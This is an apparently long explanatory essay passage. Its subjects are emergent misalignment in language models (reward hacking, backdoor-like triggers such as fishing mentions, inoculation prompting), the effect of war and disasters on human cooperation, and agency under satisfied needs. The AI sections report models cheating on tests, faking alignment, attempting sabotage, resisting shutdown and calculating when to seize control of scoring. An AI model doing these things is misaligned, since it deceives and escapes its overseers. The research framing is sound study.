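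Reward hacking can have the same effect. Mia Taylor and colleagues showed this in 2025 by fine-tuning models on examples of hacking in harmless tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments that the company had used for its real products. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to fake agreement with its trainers' aims, cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, none of which the training tasks had called for. Because the researchers had told the model about the cheats, the experiment shows what can follow from reward hacking but not how often this would happen without that information.

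Reward hacking doesn't always spread like this. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models moving from single shortcuts to general strategies against whatever judges them, but only "in some cases". Bad behaviour can also spread from other kinds of training. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that training models against their own beliefs can induce misalignment.

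A developer who finds a problem like this might add more good examples. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that this can hide the problem. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes. Twenty per cent were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of general questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

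In another experiment, they trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models general questions, and sometimes told them to put the answer in a template that looked like Python code. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Model | No template, any mixture up to 90% insecure code | Template, 20% insecure code | Template, 90% insecure code |
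|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

A developer who tested these models only with ordinary questions would have thought them nearly harmless. Even after further training on 10,000 helpful conversations, models that had learned from insecure code could still give misaligned answers to prompts that resembled code. MacDiarmid and colleagues had seen something similar, since later safety training made their model behave well in chat but not in agentic tasks. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that safety training can reduce or worsen misalignment, depending on the design of the training environment.

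### Giving permission during training

In inoculation prompting, the developer leaves the bad behaviour in the training examples but adds an instruction that asks for it or allows it, then removes the instruction when people use the model. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that when they presented reward hacking as acceptable during training, the model still learned to hack but the wider misalignment largely disappeared.

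Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, began with a harmless case, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained this way normally picks up both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples and removed it for the test, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When they used an instruction about capitals instead, the model learned only the Spanish.

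They then tried to prevent three sets of training examples from causing emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art and music. The tastes were harmless, but training on them had also made the model misaligned. In all three cases, adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced misalignment in the test. The models still learned the narrow habits, so those trained on insecure code kept writing it. The result also held for GPT-4.1-mini and for Qwen, a separate family of models.

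Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) reported similar results in four settings in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. To prevent reward hacking, for example, their training prompts asked for code that worked only on the given test cases. The models learned less of the bad behaviour without losing much of the ability the training was meant to teach. Instructions that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training were better at preventing it when used during training.

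Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising. Training a model on insecure code with no explanation has to change its general tendencies to make such code more likely. If an instruction has already told the model to be malicious, less has to change. Two of their experiments support this. In one, an instruction that resembled a working one but didn't mention the bad behaviour had no protective effect. In the other, telling a model that it was Alice inoculated it against writing in capitals, but only after it had been taught that an assistant called Alice always writes in capitals.

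But the instruction may also teach the model when to misbehave. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models gave misaligned answers when the instruction appeared again. They also did so when given similarly worded instructions, including harmless ones and ones with the opposite meaning. The problem shrank but didn't disappear when the model trained on its own outputs or on examples that included reasoning, as in the reinforcement learning that companies use. Tan and colleagues had also noticed that an instruction such as "You write insecure code" could bring out wider misalignment in inoculated models.

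Finding a good instruction can be difficult too. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that instructions often failed to bring out the bad behaviour in models before fine-tuning, perhaps because those models refuse harmful requests. Such instructions should protect poorly, according to the rule that Wichers and colleagues proposed. *Inoculation Adapters* tested ten rewordings, and asking the model to play a villainous adviser produced the most misalignment.

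These experiments suggest that what a model learns from an action depends partly on the reason it is given for the action. Training on the same insecure code affects a model differently depending on whether it was told to write that code.

### A goal that was always different, or one that changed

An agent that starts to pursue the wrong goal after its conditions change may have had that goal all along, or further training may have given it a new one. These cases resemble Ana, who never cared about the fish, and Dan, whose concern faded after the quota rose. They are easier to tell apart in artificial agents than in people, because developers can keep copies from before the change and switch learning off.

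| Test | If the goal was always different | If further training changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Put the earlier copy in the new situation, with learning off | It pursues the wrong goal | It pursues the intended goal |
| Return the later copy to the old situation | It behaves as it did before | It may behave differently |
| Repeat the further training with harmless examples | The wrong goal still appears | The wrong goal doesn't appear |

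The CoinRun agent belongs in the middle column because it ran past the coin as soon as the coin was moved, before it could have learned anything from the new levels. More varied training beforehand would have helped, but protecting the agent from later training would not have.

The models trained on insecure code belong mostly in the last column. They behaved well before the fine-tuning, and models trained on similar but harmless examples continued to behave well. The developer can return to the copy from before the fine-tuning, or change the examples or the instructions that go with them.

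Some agents fit both descriptions. Brown and Young's agent, whose training switched from blue diamonds to red crosses, gained a new preference and kept its old one. In a maze with only a red cross, the new goal would have seemed to replace the old one. Similarly, good behaviour after safety training may mean that the bad tendency has gone, or only that its trigger, such as a mention of fish, is absent. To find out, testers need to bring back features of the earlier training, which they can do only if they know what it contained.

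Even the earlier copy of a language model can be hard to classify. Its training text includes many villains, and it can often play one on request. Tan and colleagues' explanation of inoculation depends on the model already connecting insecure code with malice, since otherwise an instruction to be malicious would not make such code less surprising. Fine-tuning may therefore have made an existing character more prominent instead of creating a new goal. Showing that the earlier copy behaves well without special prompting would not rule this out. Better evidence would come from looking for the same internal pattern in both copies and checking whether suppressing it in the later copy removes the misalignment.

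## Human values when scarcity and danger recede

To learn how safety affects human values, researchers have to compare people who lived through different conditions or survey the same population at different times, because they can't test an earlier copy of a person as they can with a trained model.

Sebastian Junger argues, in RadioWest's summary, that war makes people band together in pursuit of a clear goal, while modern life breaks those connections and leaves people lonely. The Modern War Institute quotes him telling an audience at West Point that soldiers "all but ignore differences of race, religion and politics within their platoon" and then come home to a society full of contempt. In the interview that Tyre quotes, Junger doesn't treat self-interest as a fault. He says safety gives people time to develop ideas, and he credits it with both the bow and arrow and the iPhone. He thinks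 danger came and went often enough in small traditional societies to keep people somewhere between self-interest and commitment to the group.

Tyre's inference that hardship was supplying part of the value of belonging rests on several claims, any of which could be false while the others are true:

- Danger makes people more cooperative.
- They cooperate more with the people around them, and don't just become more hostile to an enemy.
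- The effect fades once they are safe.
- People who are safe still value belonging.

### Cooperation after war

Sierra Leone's civil war lasted from 1991 to 2002 and killed more than 50,000 civilians. John Bellows and Edward Miguel surveyed over 10,000 households there three to five years after the war ended. People whose households had suffered violence were 6.5 percentage points more likely than others to go to community meetings and 2.6 points more likely to vote.

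Bauer, Blattman and colleagues (2016), in *Can War Foster Cooperation?*, describe two experiments in Sierra Leone eight years after the war. In one, adults anonymously divided rewards between themselves and another person. Victims of violence were less selfish than non-victims by 23 percentage points when the other person came from the same village, but there was no comparable difference when that person came from a distant village. In the other experiment, young street footballers who had seen more of the war gave more to their teammates but not to their opponents. They also received more yellow and red cards.

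Bauer and colleagues then reanalysed the data from 16 studies of various wars. On average, exposure to violence raised an index of cooperation by 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the unexposed group to about its 53rd percentile. In games with members of a person's own group, the effect was about 0.25, which corresponds to the 60th percentile. With outsiders it was 0.04, based on only four estimates, and could easily be due to chance. Exposure had no clear effect on trust.

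*Attitudinal and Behavioral Legacies of Wartime Violence* (Barceló, 2025), a much larger analysis, is less encouraging. It combines 172 studies from more than 50 countries. The table gives some of the average effects. The last column covers only studies in which something close to chance, such as an arbitrary boundary, determined who was exposed to violence. "Uncertain" marks estimates that are not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

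| Outcome | All studies | Studies closest to an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part in social groups | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Political participation | 0.06 | 0.04 (uncertain) |
| Altruism | 0.05 (uncertain) | below zero (uncertain) |
| Hostility to wartime enemies | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Feeling threatened by them | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Voting for one's own group | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Identifying with one's own group | 0.08 | 0.04 |
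| Trust in one's own group | 0.05 | 0.03 (uncertain) |

Voting in general and trust in people in general did not change. Barceló standardised exposure as well as the outcomes, whereas Bauer and colleagues compared exposed people with unexposed people, so their effect sizes aren't directly comparable. Even so, war reliably turns people towards their own side and against the other, and does little or nothing to make them kinder in general.

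Who counts as "their own side" depends on the war. In Tajikistan, neighbours often fought neighbours, and more than a decade later people who had experienced violence trusted an anonymous person from their own village less, although they joined more local groups. FREE Policy Briefs (2025) cites a study in which Uzbek victims of violence in Kyrgyzstan cooperated less with everyone, including other Uzbeks. *War exposure, altruism and the recalibration of welfare tradeoffs* reports an experiment in which 1,521 refugees from Syria and Iraq were less generous to people they found more threatening, such as outsiders, men and the young, and exposure to war widened this gap.

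Larger samples cannot fix the biases in these comparisons. Attackers may target leading families, who were already active in the community. The least sociable people may leave for good, so that a survey reaches only the neighbours who stayed. Errors in memory also distort the results. Barceló found that violence had a larger effect on group participation when people reported their own exposure than when researchers took it from records, and the effect on participation was no longer significant after a correction for selective publication. The results on hostility to enemies held up under both checks.

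The studies also compare people who suffered more with people in the same country who suffered less, whereas Junger is talking about whole societies. If a war drew everyone together equally, this method would not detect the effect.

### How long it lasts

Most of these studies were done long after the fighting, with a median gap of 11 years in Barceló's collection. If people become more self-interested again once they are safe, the difference between victims and their neighbours should shrink over those years, but Bauer and colleagues found no sign of this. In some studies, the effects were largest in people who had been children or adolescents during the war. These findings look more like a lasting change in what people care about than the back-and-forth Junger describes.

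One small study partly fits Junger's description. Science News' *Humans* reported that Ayelet Gneezy and Daniel Fessler had older Israelis play games for money before, during and after the 2006 war with Hezbollah. In one game, a player can send money to a partner. The experimenter triples it, and the partner decides how much to return. According to Live Science's *War's Cost*, partners in peacetime returned about the same proportion however much they had received. During the war, a player who sent a few dollars got back only about 25 per cent, while one who sent the full $50 got back 150 per cent, or $75. The change was temporary. People rewarded generosity and punished meanness more strictly during the war, which isn't quite the selflessness Junger has in mind. The study had about 50 participants, and other events in those months could have affected them.

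A draft lottery in Turkey helps test whether the effects of war on soldiers' values last after they return home. Between 1984 and 2011, the army drafted nearly all young men and assigned them to bases by lot. About a quarter went to areas where it was fighting Kurdish insurgents. Kibris and Cesur (2022), in *Does War Foster Cooperation or Parochialism?*, surveyed 5,024 veterans in provinces far from the conflict. Men who had served where the fighting was intense were no more active in clubs, parties or elections than men assigned to quiet bases. They scored 0.3 standard deviations higher on an index of animosity, which covered support for a military solution and reluctance to live next to minorities. Most of these differences lasted for years after discharge.

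These men went home to peaceful towns with nothing to rebuild. The result therefore suggests that some of the extra participation found elsewhere comes from living in a damaged community, and that people don't keep the habit after they leave. Bauer and colleagues had doubted such explanations because victims are also more generous in anonymous games, where helping brings no return, and because effects appear even in young children. Both views could be right, since the Turkish survey measured participation, not generosity in games. It also studied veterans, and Bauer and colleagues found smaller effects in combatants than in civilians.

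The lottery can't test the part of Junger's theory about the platoon, because all the men had spent months living closely with other soldiers, even those who never saw combat.

### Disasters

Studies of earthquakes and floods come closer than studies of war to isolating the effect of danger, because there is no enemy and no one is targeted for being prominent in the village.

Charles Fritz, a sociologist whose work Junger draws on, argued in an essay written in 1961 that disasters often leave survivors in better spirits than outsiders expect. He reasoned that everyone faces the same threat openly, the work is obvious, and distinctions of rank stop mattering for a while. Later research supports at least his account of how people behave. John Drury and colleagues interviewed 21 survivors of 11 emergencies for a 2009 paper, and most of them recalled strangers helping one another. Many attributed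 this to a feeling that they were all in it together. Interviews with survivors leave out those who died, and people who pushed past others may prefer not to recall it.

Evidence on timing supports Junger more in studies of earthquakes than in studies of war. In *Natural Disasters and Indicators of Social Cohesion* (2017), Aitor Caló-Blanco and colleagues compared regions of Chile that had felt different earthquakes. Cohesion rose after a large earthquake and slowly declined in quieter years. In China, researchers happened to measure children's generosity shortly before the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake. A month after it, nine-year-olds gave away more than children of that age had before, and six-year-olds gave less. Three years later, generosity at both ages had returned to its earlier level.

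Not every disaster has this effect. A study of rural Chile after the 2010 earthquake found that people in the affected villages trusted each other as much as people elsewhere did, but returned less of what others entrusted to them.

### Inglehart's two hypotheses

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart's scarcity hypothesis is that people put the highest value on whatever is in short supply. His socialisation hypothesis is that people's basic values mostly reflect the conditions of their youth and change little afterwards. A woman who grew up hungry may go on worrying about money long after she has plenty, while her children take food for granted and care about other things. If both hypotheses are right, a society's values should change slowly after it becomes secure, as one generation replaces another.

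He tested this by asking people to choose the two most important of four national goals: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government, and protecting free speech. He called those who chose order and prices materialists, and those who chose the other two postmaterialists. Materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by about four to one in six Western European countries in 1970 and 1971. The ratio was more than ten to one among people over 65, while the two groups were about equal in the generation born after the Second World War.

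Surveys followed the same birth cohorts over the next 35 years and found that they did not become steadily more materialist with age, as they would have if young people had simply outgrown their idealism. Every cohort moved towards materialism when inflation was high and moved back when it fell. So the answers reflect both a quick response to conditions and a slow change from one generation to the next.

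The World Values Survey, which Inglehart led for many years, extended the work to about a hundred countries. People in richer countries tend to put more weight on self-expression and tolerance and less on survival. In 2000, Inglehart and Wayne Baker also found that values differed greatly between equally wealthy countries with different religious histories, which neither hypothesis predicts.

The measure has had persistent critics. Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt pointed out in 1991 that its four goals mention prices but not jobs. When inflation fell and unemployment rose in the 1980s, the only economic goal on the list was fighting rising prices, which didn't match people's worries about jobs. Some chose free speech or more say in government instead, and so were counted as less materialist. In a later experiment, Clarke and colleagues replaced rising prices with creating jobs for some respondents,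 and the share of materialists changed considerably. Raymond Duch and Michaell Taylor argued in 1993 that education and the current state of the economy explained the answers better than conditions in youth did. Their argument is a serious objection to the socialisation hypothesis, but a weaker one to the idea that security matters.

Inglehart's theory conflicts with Junger's less than it seems to. A longer version of his questionnaire counts a friendlier, less impersonal society as a postmaterialist goal. If community has become scarce, the scarcity hypothesis predicts that secure people will value it more, even while they do less to maintain it. Inglehart also expected insecurity to make people unite, conform and reject outsiders. Barceló's results support only some of this. War hardened attitudes to the enemy but had no consistent effect on authoritarian views or on tolerance of groups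 uninvolved in the conflict.

### Trust and generosity in safer societies

By most measures, the safest societies are not the least cooperative, which is evidence against the idea that safety makes people selfish. In the 2017–2022 round of the World Values Survey, more than 70 per cent of Norwegians said that most people can be trusted, compared with about 5 per cent of Colombians. For a 2019 study, Alain Cohn and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets in 40 countries. Staff in Switzerland and the Nordic countries were among the most likely to contact the owner. The owner could be reached only by email, which probably lowered the contact rates in countries where people rarely use it.

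Differences between countries don't show what happens when one country becomes safer. Trust in other people can evidently rise or fall as a country grows richer and safer. Denmark and the United States both grew richer over the last half-century, but the share of people who trust others rose in Denmark from 47 per cent in 1979 to 79 per cent in 2009, while in the United States it fell from about 46 per cent in 1972 to 34 per cent in 2018.

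The survey question is also vague. Jan Delhey and colleagues showed in 2011 that people in rich countries take "most people" to mean a wider circle than people in some poorer countries, who think mainly of those they know. The trust it measures is also different from what Junger misses. A Norwegian may trust strangers enough to leave a pram outside a café and still have nobody to call in a crisis.

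Henri Santos and colleagues (2017) estimated that individualism has risen by about 12 per cent worldwide since 1960, based on surveys of values and records of household size, divorce and living alone. Economic development was the best predictor of the rise. Shawn Rhoads and colleagues (2021) found that more individualist countries were also more altruistic, in a comparison of seven kinds of altruism that included donating blood and giving to charity.

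Hardship that falls on one household may even have the opposite effect from hardship that falls on everyone. James Andreoni and colleagues delivered envelopes of money to rich and poor Dutch homes, as if by mistake, and the rich returned more of them. The researchers attributed most of the difference to the financial strain on poor households. Poverty didn't make these households selfless, but it wasn't a hardship they shared with the person who had lost the envelope, whereas Fritz's survivors were all in trouble together.

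### Three readings of the same change

Suppose people in a river town used to help their neighbours every spring when the water rose. Then the government built a dam, and thirty years later hardly anyone knows the people next door. We could describe what happened in at least three ways.

The townspeople's values may have changed, because they or their children stopped caring about the neighbours. Or they may have the same disposition as ever, to help in danger and otherwise mind their own business, and the danger has gone. Or they may care about one another as much as before, but only the flood gave them a way to act on it. Whether a disposition that depends on danger could count as the townspeople's own value is a philosophical question, but we can investigate what would happen next.

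| Reading | The dam fails | The town organises demanding shared work with no danger |
|---|---|---|
| Values changed | Older people help; those who grew up with the dam do so less | Few come, and they stop when nobody presses them |
| Fixed response to danger | People of all ages help at once, then stop | Little changes |
| Value without an outlet | People of all ages help at once | People come, grow closer and want to continue |

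The last two readings make the same prediction about the dam, so a new flood can't show which is right. It can provide evidence against the idea that people have stopped caring, and the COVID-19 pandemic provided some. According to the *World Happiness Report* for 2022, the rate at which people gave to charity, volunteered or helped a stranger was about a quarter higher in 2021 than before the pandemic. Many of those people had known only peace and plenty. Some of the increase may be an artefact of the polling, which had switched from visits to telephone calls in many countries.

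No single explanation fits all the evidence on war and disaster. Generosity that rises after an earthquake and then fades looks like a response to conditions, while the Turkish veterans' animosity, which lasted for years in peaceful towns, looks like a change in values. In the Sierra Leone studies generosity lasted too, which is evidence against a general rule that people keep the hostility danger produces but lose the solidarity.

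### Shared effort without danger

Whether people respond to shared work when nobody is in danger is the more useful test, and there have been several experiments on it.

Having an opponent is often enough to make people cooperate more with their own group, even when they stand to lose only a little money. In a 1994 laboratory study by Gary Bornstein and Meyrav Ben-Yossef, people decided whether to give up money for the good of their team. They were about twice as likely to do so when their team was competing against another as when it played alone, although the payoffs for cooperating were otherwise the same.

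Contests have the same drawback as wars, in a milder form. Matt Lowe (2021) randomly assigned Indian men of different castes to cricket teams. Men with teammates from other castes made more friends across caste lines, while facing opponents from other castes reduced contact. In Iraq, Salma Mousa (2020) placed Christians who had fled the Islamic State on football teams that were either all-Christian or included Muslims. Christians on mixed teams became more willing to train with Muslims and to sign up for a mixed team the next season, but they were not noticeably friendlier to Muslims they hadn't played with.

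Cooperation can grow without an opponent too. Eiluned Pearce and colleagues followed adult evening classes for seven months in 2015. Members of the singing classes felt close sooner than members of the craft and creative writing classes, but the other classes had caught up by the end. This is hard to explain if closeness needs danger. But the participants had chosen to take a class, and nobody asked them to sacrifice anything for it.

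A large trial in Sierra Leone had more discouraging results. Katherine Casey, Rachel Glennerster and Edward Miguel studied a programme that gave villages money and helped them choose and run projects together. Bauer and colleagues cite the trial because local incomes and market activity rose while cooperation and attendance at meetings did not. It is just as relevant here because the villagers had both a shared task and the means to carry it out. The results are also evidence against the simplest version of Junger's claim, since cooperation didn't fall as people became better off.

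These results count against the idea that only danger brings people together. They give weaker support to the idea that people in safety have plenty of fellow feeling but no outlet for it, since most towns already have a choir, a football club or a food bank short of volunteers, and most residents don't take part. Residents may not much want to. Or belonging to a group may be worth little until enough other people have joined, a problem that a flood solves by bringing everyone out on the same night. An experiment could separate these explanations by using encouragement to get most of a street to join a group at once, then withdrawing it and counting who still attends a year later.

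## Loss of agency when need and resistance disappear

Even with a dam, the people of the river town still have jobs to do and children to raise. Tyre's conjecture about the over-relaxed person is about a much more extreme case, in which an agent meets so little need or resistance that it gradually stops acting. People call this "loss of agency", but they also use the term for at least two other situations.

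| Situation | Example | What happens if a need arises |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has no unmet aim | The cleaning robot in an empty building | It acts |
| The agent has aims but doesn't act on them | Some people with brain injuries | It does little unless someone prompts it |
| Someone else controls the outcome | A prisoner | It tries, but its efforts change little |

The French neurologist Dominique Laplane described patients with damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, who would sit for hours doing nothing. When someone asked them to do a demanding task, they could often do it well. An agent that does nothing may therefore still have unmet needs.

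### Two accounts of agency

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. In one example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If the cheese moves mostly to the left and the mouse can learn this, it starts going left. A stone that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

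Now suppose there is always cheese on both sides. The mouse has no reason to prefer either side, and making the floor more slippery won't change what it does. It may still be an agent by this definition, which depends on what the mouse would do if its choices mattered again. To find out, an experimenter has to take away some of the cheese and see whether the mouse adapts, which would show that it was already an agent when both sides had cheese.

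Under this definition, an ordinary thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would go on switching the heater as before if the heater started cooling the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently for such a heater. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues say that a trained policy with learning switched off is generally not an agent, though the training process is. On this account, the cleaning robot probably stopped being an agent when its owner switched learning off, even if it cleaned for years afterwards.

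Their method also tests what an agent values for its own sake. The mouse adapts to the ice only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese. If position no longer had that effect, the mouse would ignore the ice, so it values its position only as a means. But if the townspeople would still rearrange their week to see their neighbours even if the meetings no longer helped with floods, they value the company itself.

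Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a system has agency only relative to a reference frame, which is a set of choices the observer makes. They start from four common conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Whether a system meets each condition depends on the observer's choices. For example, an observer could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so. The observer needs some further principle to dismiss that goal as meaningless.

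Whether a system with nothing left to correct still counts as an agent may depend on how long we watch it and which changes we count as adapting. An observer who watches the idle robot for one afternoon might see no adaptation, while one who stays until somebody spills flour would see some. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also discuss choosing frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour. By that standard, the longer view is better because it predicts what happens when the need returns. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

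Empowerment measures how much control an agent has, which neither of these accounts does. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed it in 2005 and defined it as the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about its later observations. An agent with four actions that reliably lead to four different results has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment, and one whose actions all lead to the same result has none. A contented person in an unlocked house may have plenty of empowerment without using it, while a prisoner pacing a cell has little.

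### Reward as the relief of a need

The prediction that a satisfied agent will become passive is clearest in homeostatic reinforcement learning. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an animal's internal state by variables such as temperature and blood glucose, each with an ideal value called its set point. The animal's drive is its distance from those set points:

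D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ\* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current value of a variable, hᵢ\* is its set point, and m and n control how fast drive grows with distance. If an outcome changes the internal state by K, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares drive to an energy of motivation, which is lowest when the animal has what it needs.

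With one variable and m = n = 1, drive equals the size of the deficit. A meal that cuts the deficit from 4 to 1 earns a reward of 3. At a deficit of 0, the same meal takes the animal 3 past its set point and earns −3. If something outside the animal holds the deficit at 0 whatever the animal does, every action earns a reward of 0. The formula then predicts that the animal will be indifferent between lying still and running around, though a small penalty for effort would be enough to make it lie still.

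Motivation can fade before the need is gone. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the drive from a single deficit is the mth root of that deficit raised to the power n, and reward is the reduction in drive. They get the most realistic behaviour when n is greater than m and both are greater than 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, drive is the square of the deficit, so one unit of food gives a reward of 16 − 9 = 7 when the deficit is 4, but only 1 when the deficit is 1.

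An animal with this kind of reward can't gain by creating needs just to relieve them. If it lets its deficit rise from 0 to 3 and then eats, it loses 3 and gets 3 back one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is −3 + 2.7 = −0.3. The cleaning robot could gain by spilling its dirt only because its score never went down for spills. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, when future rewards count for less than immediate ones, the behaviour that earns the most reward also minimises the discounted total distance from the set point.

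That total includes the future, so an animal may have a reason to act even when nothing is wrong yet. For example, animals eat and drink before they have any detectable deficit. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, shortly after a distinctive cue. The drop in temperature was large on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

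The simulated agents in the paper learned the same response. Such an agent therefore becomes passive only if it has no deficit now and expects to have none later, whatever it does. This is why an artificial agent already receiving the maximum reward may still work hard to avoid being switched off.

### The dark room

A similar puzzle arises for the free-energy principle, neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of the brain. Roughly, it holds that living things act to keep surprise low. The surprise of a state is −ln p, where p is the state's probability under the agent's model. Keramati and Gutkin point out that we can interpret their drive as surprise in this sense.

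An agent that wanted to avoid surprise could apparently find a dark, quiet room and stay there. *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argues that perception and action must do more than reduce surprise, because this choice has limited appeal.

Defenders of the theory reply that surprise depends on the agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes how unpredictable an agent's states are in themselves from how surprising they are under that agent's model. Natural selection and experience can give an agent expectations, such as being fed and seeing daylight. Suppose a person's model gives a probability of 0.01 to being in the dark with nothing happening. The surprise is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, however predictable the darkness is. For an animal whose model gives that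 state a probability of 0.9, the surprise is only about 0.1. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* similarly notes that bats might expect to spend long periods in the dark. It treats such expectations as preferences, and its agent chooses actions based on how much surprise and uncertainty it expects to follow.

The reply explains how an agent that minimises surprise could leave the room, but it relies on expectations that look a lot like desires. If we can add an expectation for anything an animal turns out to seek, we can't use the theory to predict what the animal will seek. Whether the agent would stay restless also depends on where its expectations came from. If selection fixed them, it might never settle in the room. If it learned them from experience, a long enough stay might teach it to expect darkness, and it would then have no reason to leave.

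In the early 1950s, William Bexton, Woodburn Heron and Thomas Scott tested something close to the dark room at McGill University. They paid students well to lie on a comfortable bed wearing translucent goggles and cuffs that limited touch, with breaks for meals and the toilet. Few lasted more than two or three days. In a 2014 study, Timothy Wilson and colleagues left people alone for 15 minutes with their thoughts and a button that gave an electric shock. All of them had earlier said they would pay to avoid the shock, but 12 of 18 men and 6 of 24 women gave themselves at least one.

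### Exploring without need

Animals also stay active without an obvious unmet need. In 1950, Harry Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer put mechanical puzzles made of pins, hooks and hasps in the cages of rhesus monkeys. The monkeys worked on the puzzles and became good at opening them, although they got no food or other outside reward for it. Adding food later tended to disrupt their performance. Kay Montgomery reported in 1953 that hungry or thirsty rats explored a maze less than rats that had eaten and drunk, although other experimenters found that hunger made rats explore more.

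These results add to the evidence against Hull's view that all motivation comes from bodily needs. A defender of drive theory can add a need for stimulation, and Harlow wrote of a "manipulation drive". The theory can then still attribute all motivation to drives, but it no longer predicts that a well-fed animal will be idle. The added drive would be a better explanation if it also predicted when the animal would stop working on puzzles, as the original theory predicts when it will stop eating.

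Such a need might exist for the same reason that Singh and colleagues' best agents played with empty boxes, which prepared them for food that came later. Removing an animal's hunger wouldn't remove this need, because hunger didn't produce it within the animal's lifetime. An environment with nothing new in it might weaken the need.

### Language models without a task

Language models have no hunger, and they can also be left without a task. For its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic had two copies of the model talk to each other after minimal prompts, such as telling them that they had complete freedom. In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had moved on to themes like cosmic unity, often with profuse thanks, and some had been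 reduced to emoji or blank messages.

The lack of a task can't fully explain this, because the models reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of interactions where they had specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. Two copies of an agreeable model may amplify each other's enthusiasm. Anthropic saw something similar in a shop run by its models, where two agents with no urgent business sometimes chatted through the night about "eternal transcendence".

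In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), Stefan Szeider ran six models from four companies 18 times in all, with no assigned task and a memory that lasted between steps. Some agents started projects and worked on them over many steps. Others ran experiments on their own thinking or philosophised about what they were. Several models did the same kind of thing in every run.

None of these agents became passive, but their setups didn't allow it. A chatbot has to write something whenever its turn comes, and Szeider's program kept prompting the agents to continue. Training had also rewarded these models for being active and helpful. To test whether a model would act without being prompted, experimenters could let it end the run without penalty and check whether it resumed when something needed doing. The blank messages at the end of some Claude conversations may be the closest these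 models could get to stopping, or they may be just another pattern that two copies of the model fell into.

### Satisfying an AI's wants on purpose

Some AI safety researchers have proposed satisfying a model's unintended aims when they are easy to fulfil. If a model came out of training with the aim of getting a high score on each task, for example, its developers could give it the maximum score every time, unless they caught it undermining their control, and add a small bonus for good work.

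Suppose the maximum score is 1, honest work earns 0.6 on average, and a failed attempt to seize control of the scoring earns 0. An AI that cares only about its score would gain by trying if its chance of success were above 60 per cent. If the developers promise it a score of 1 and it is 95 per cent sure they will keep the promise, it would gain only if its chance of success were above 95 per cent. Satisfying the AI might also improve work that nobody can check, because an unsatisfied AI may stop obeying when unobserved, as a hungry dog may look for scraps once its trainer is out of sight.

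An AI that already has nearly everything it wants may lose motivation, as homeostatic theory predicts, and give up after its code fails a few tests. Proponents hope that once the desire for a high score is satisfied, other motives, such as a wish to be helpful, will have more influence. But worse motives could also gain influence, such as a desire for power that had been weaker than the desire for high scores.

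The developers also have to find out what the AI wants, and it has to believe their promises. In an informal trial, Claude Opus 4.6 mostly denied having preferences of its own. When offered various payments for a task, it reluctantly chose a donation to charity in one sample and refused to choose in the other. Even the proposal's supporters don't expect it to restrain an AI far more powerful than people, because such an AI could be nearly certain of success.

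### When helpful systems take over people's choices

People could also lose agency because a system is too good at giving them what they want. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that this loss is likely even if an AI is truthful, does not seek power for itself and understands people's intentions perfectly.

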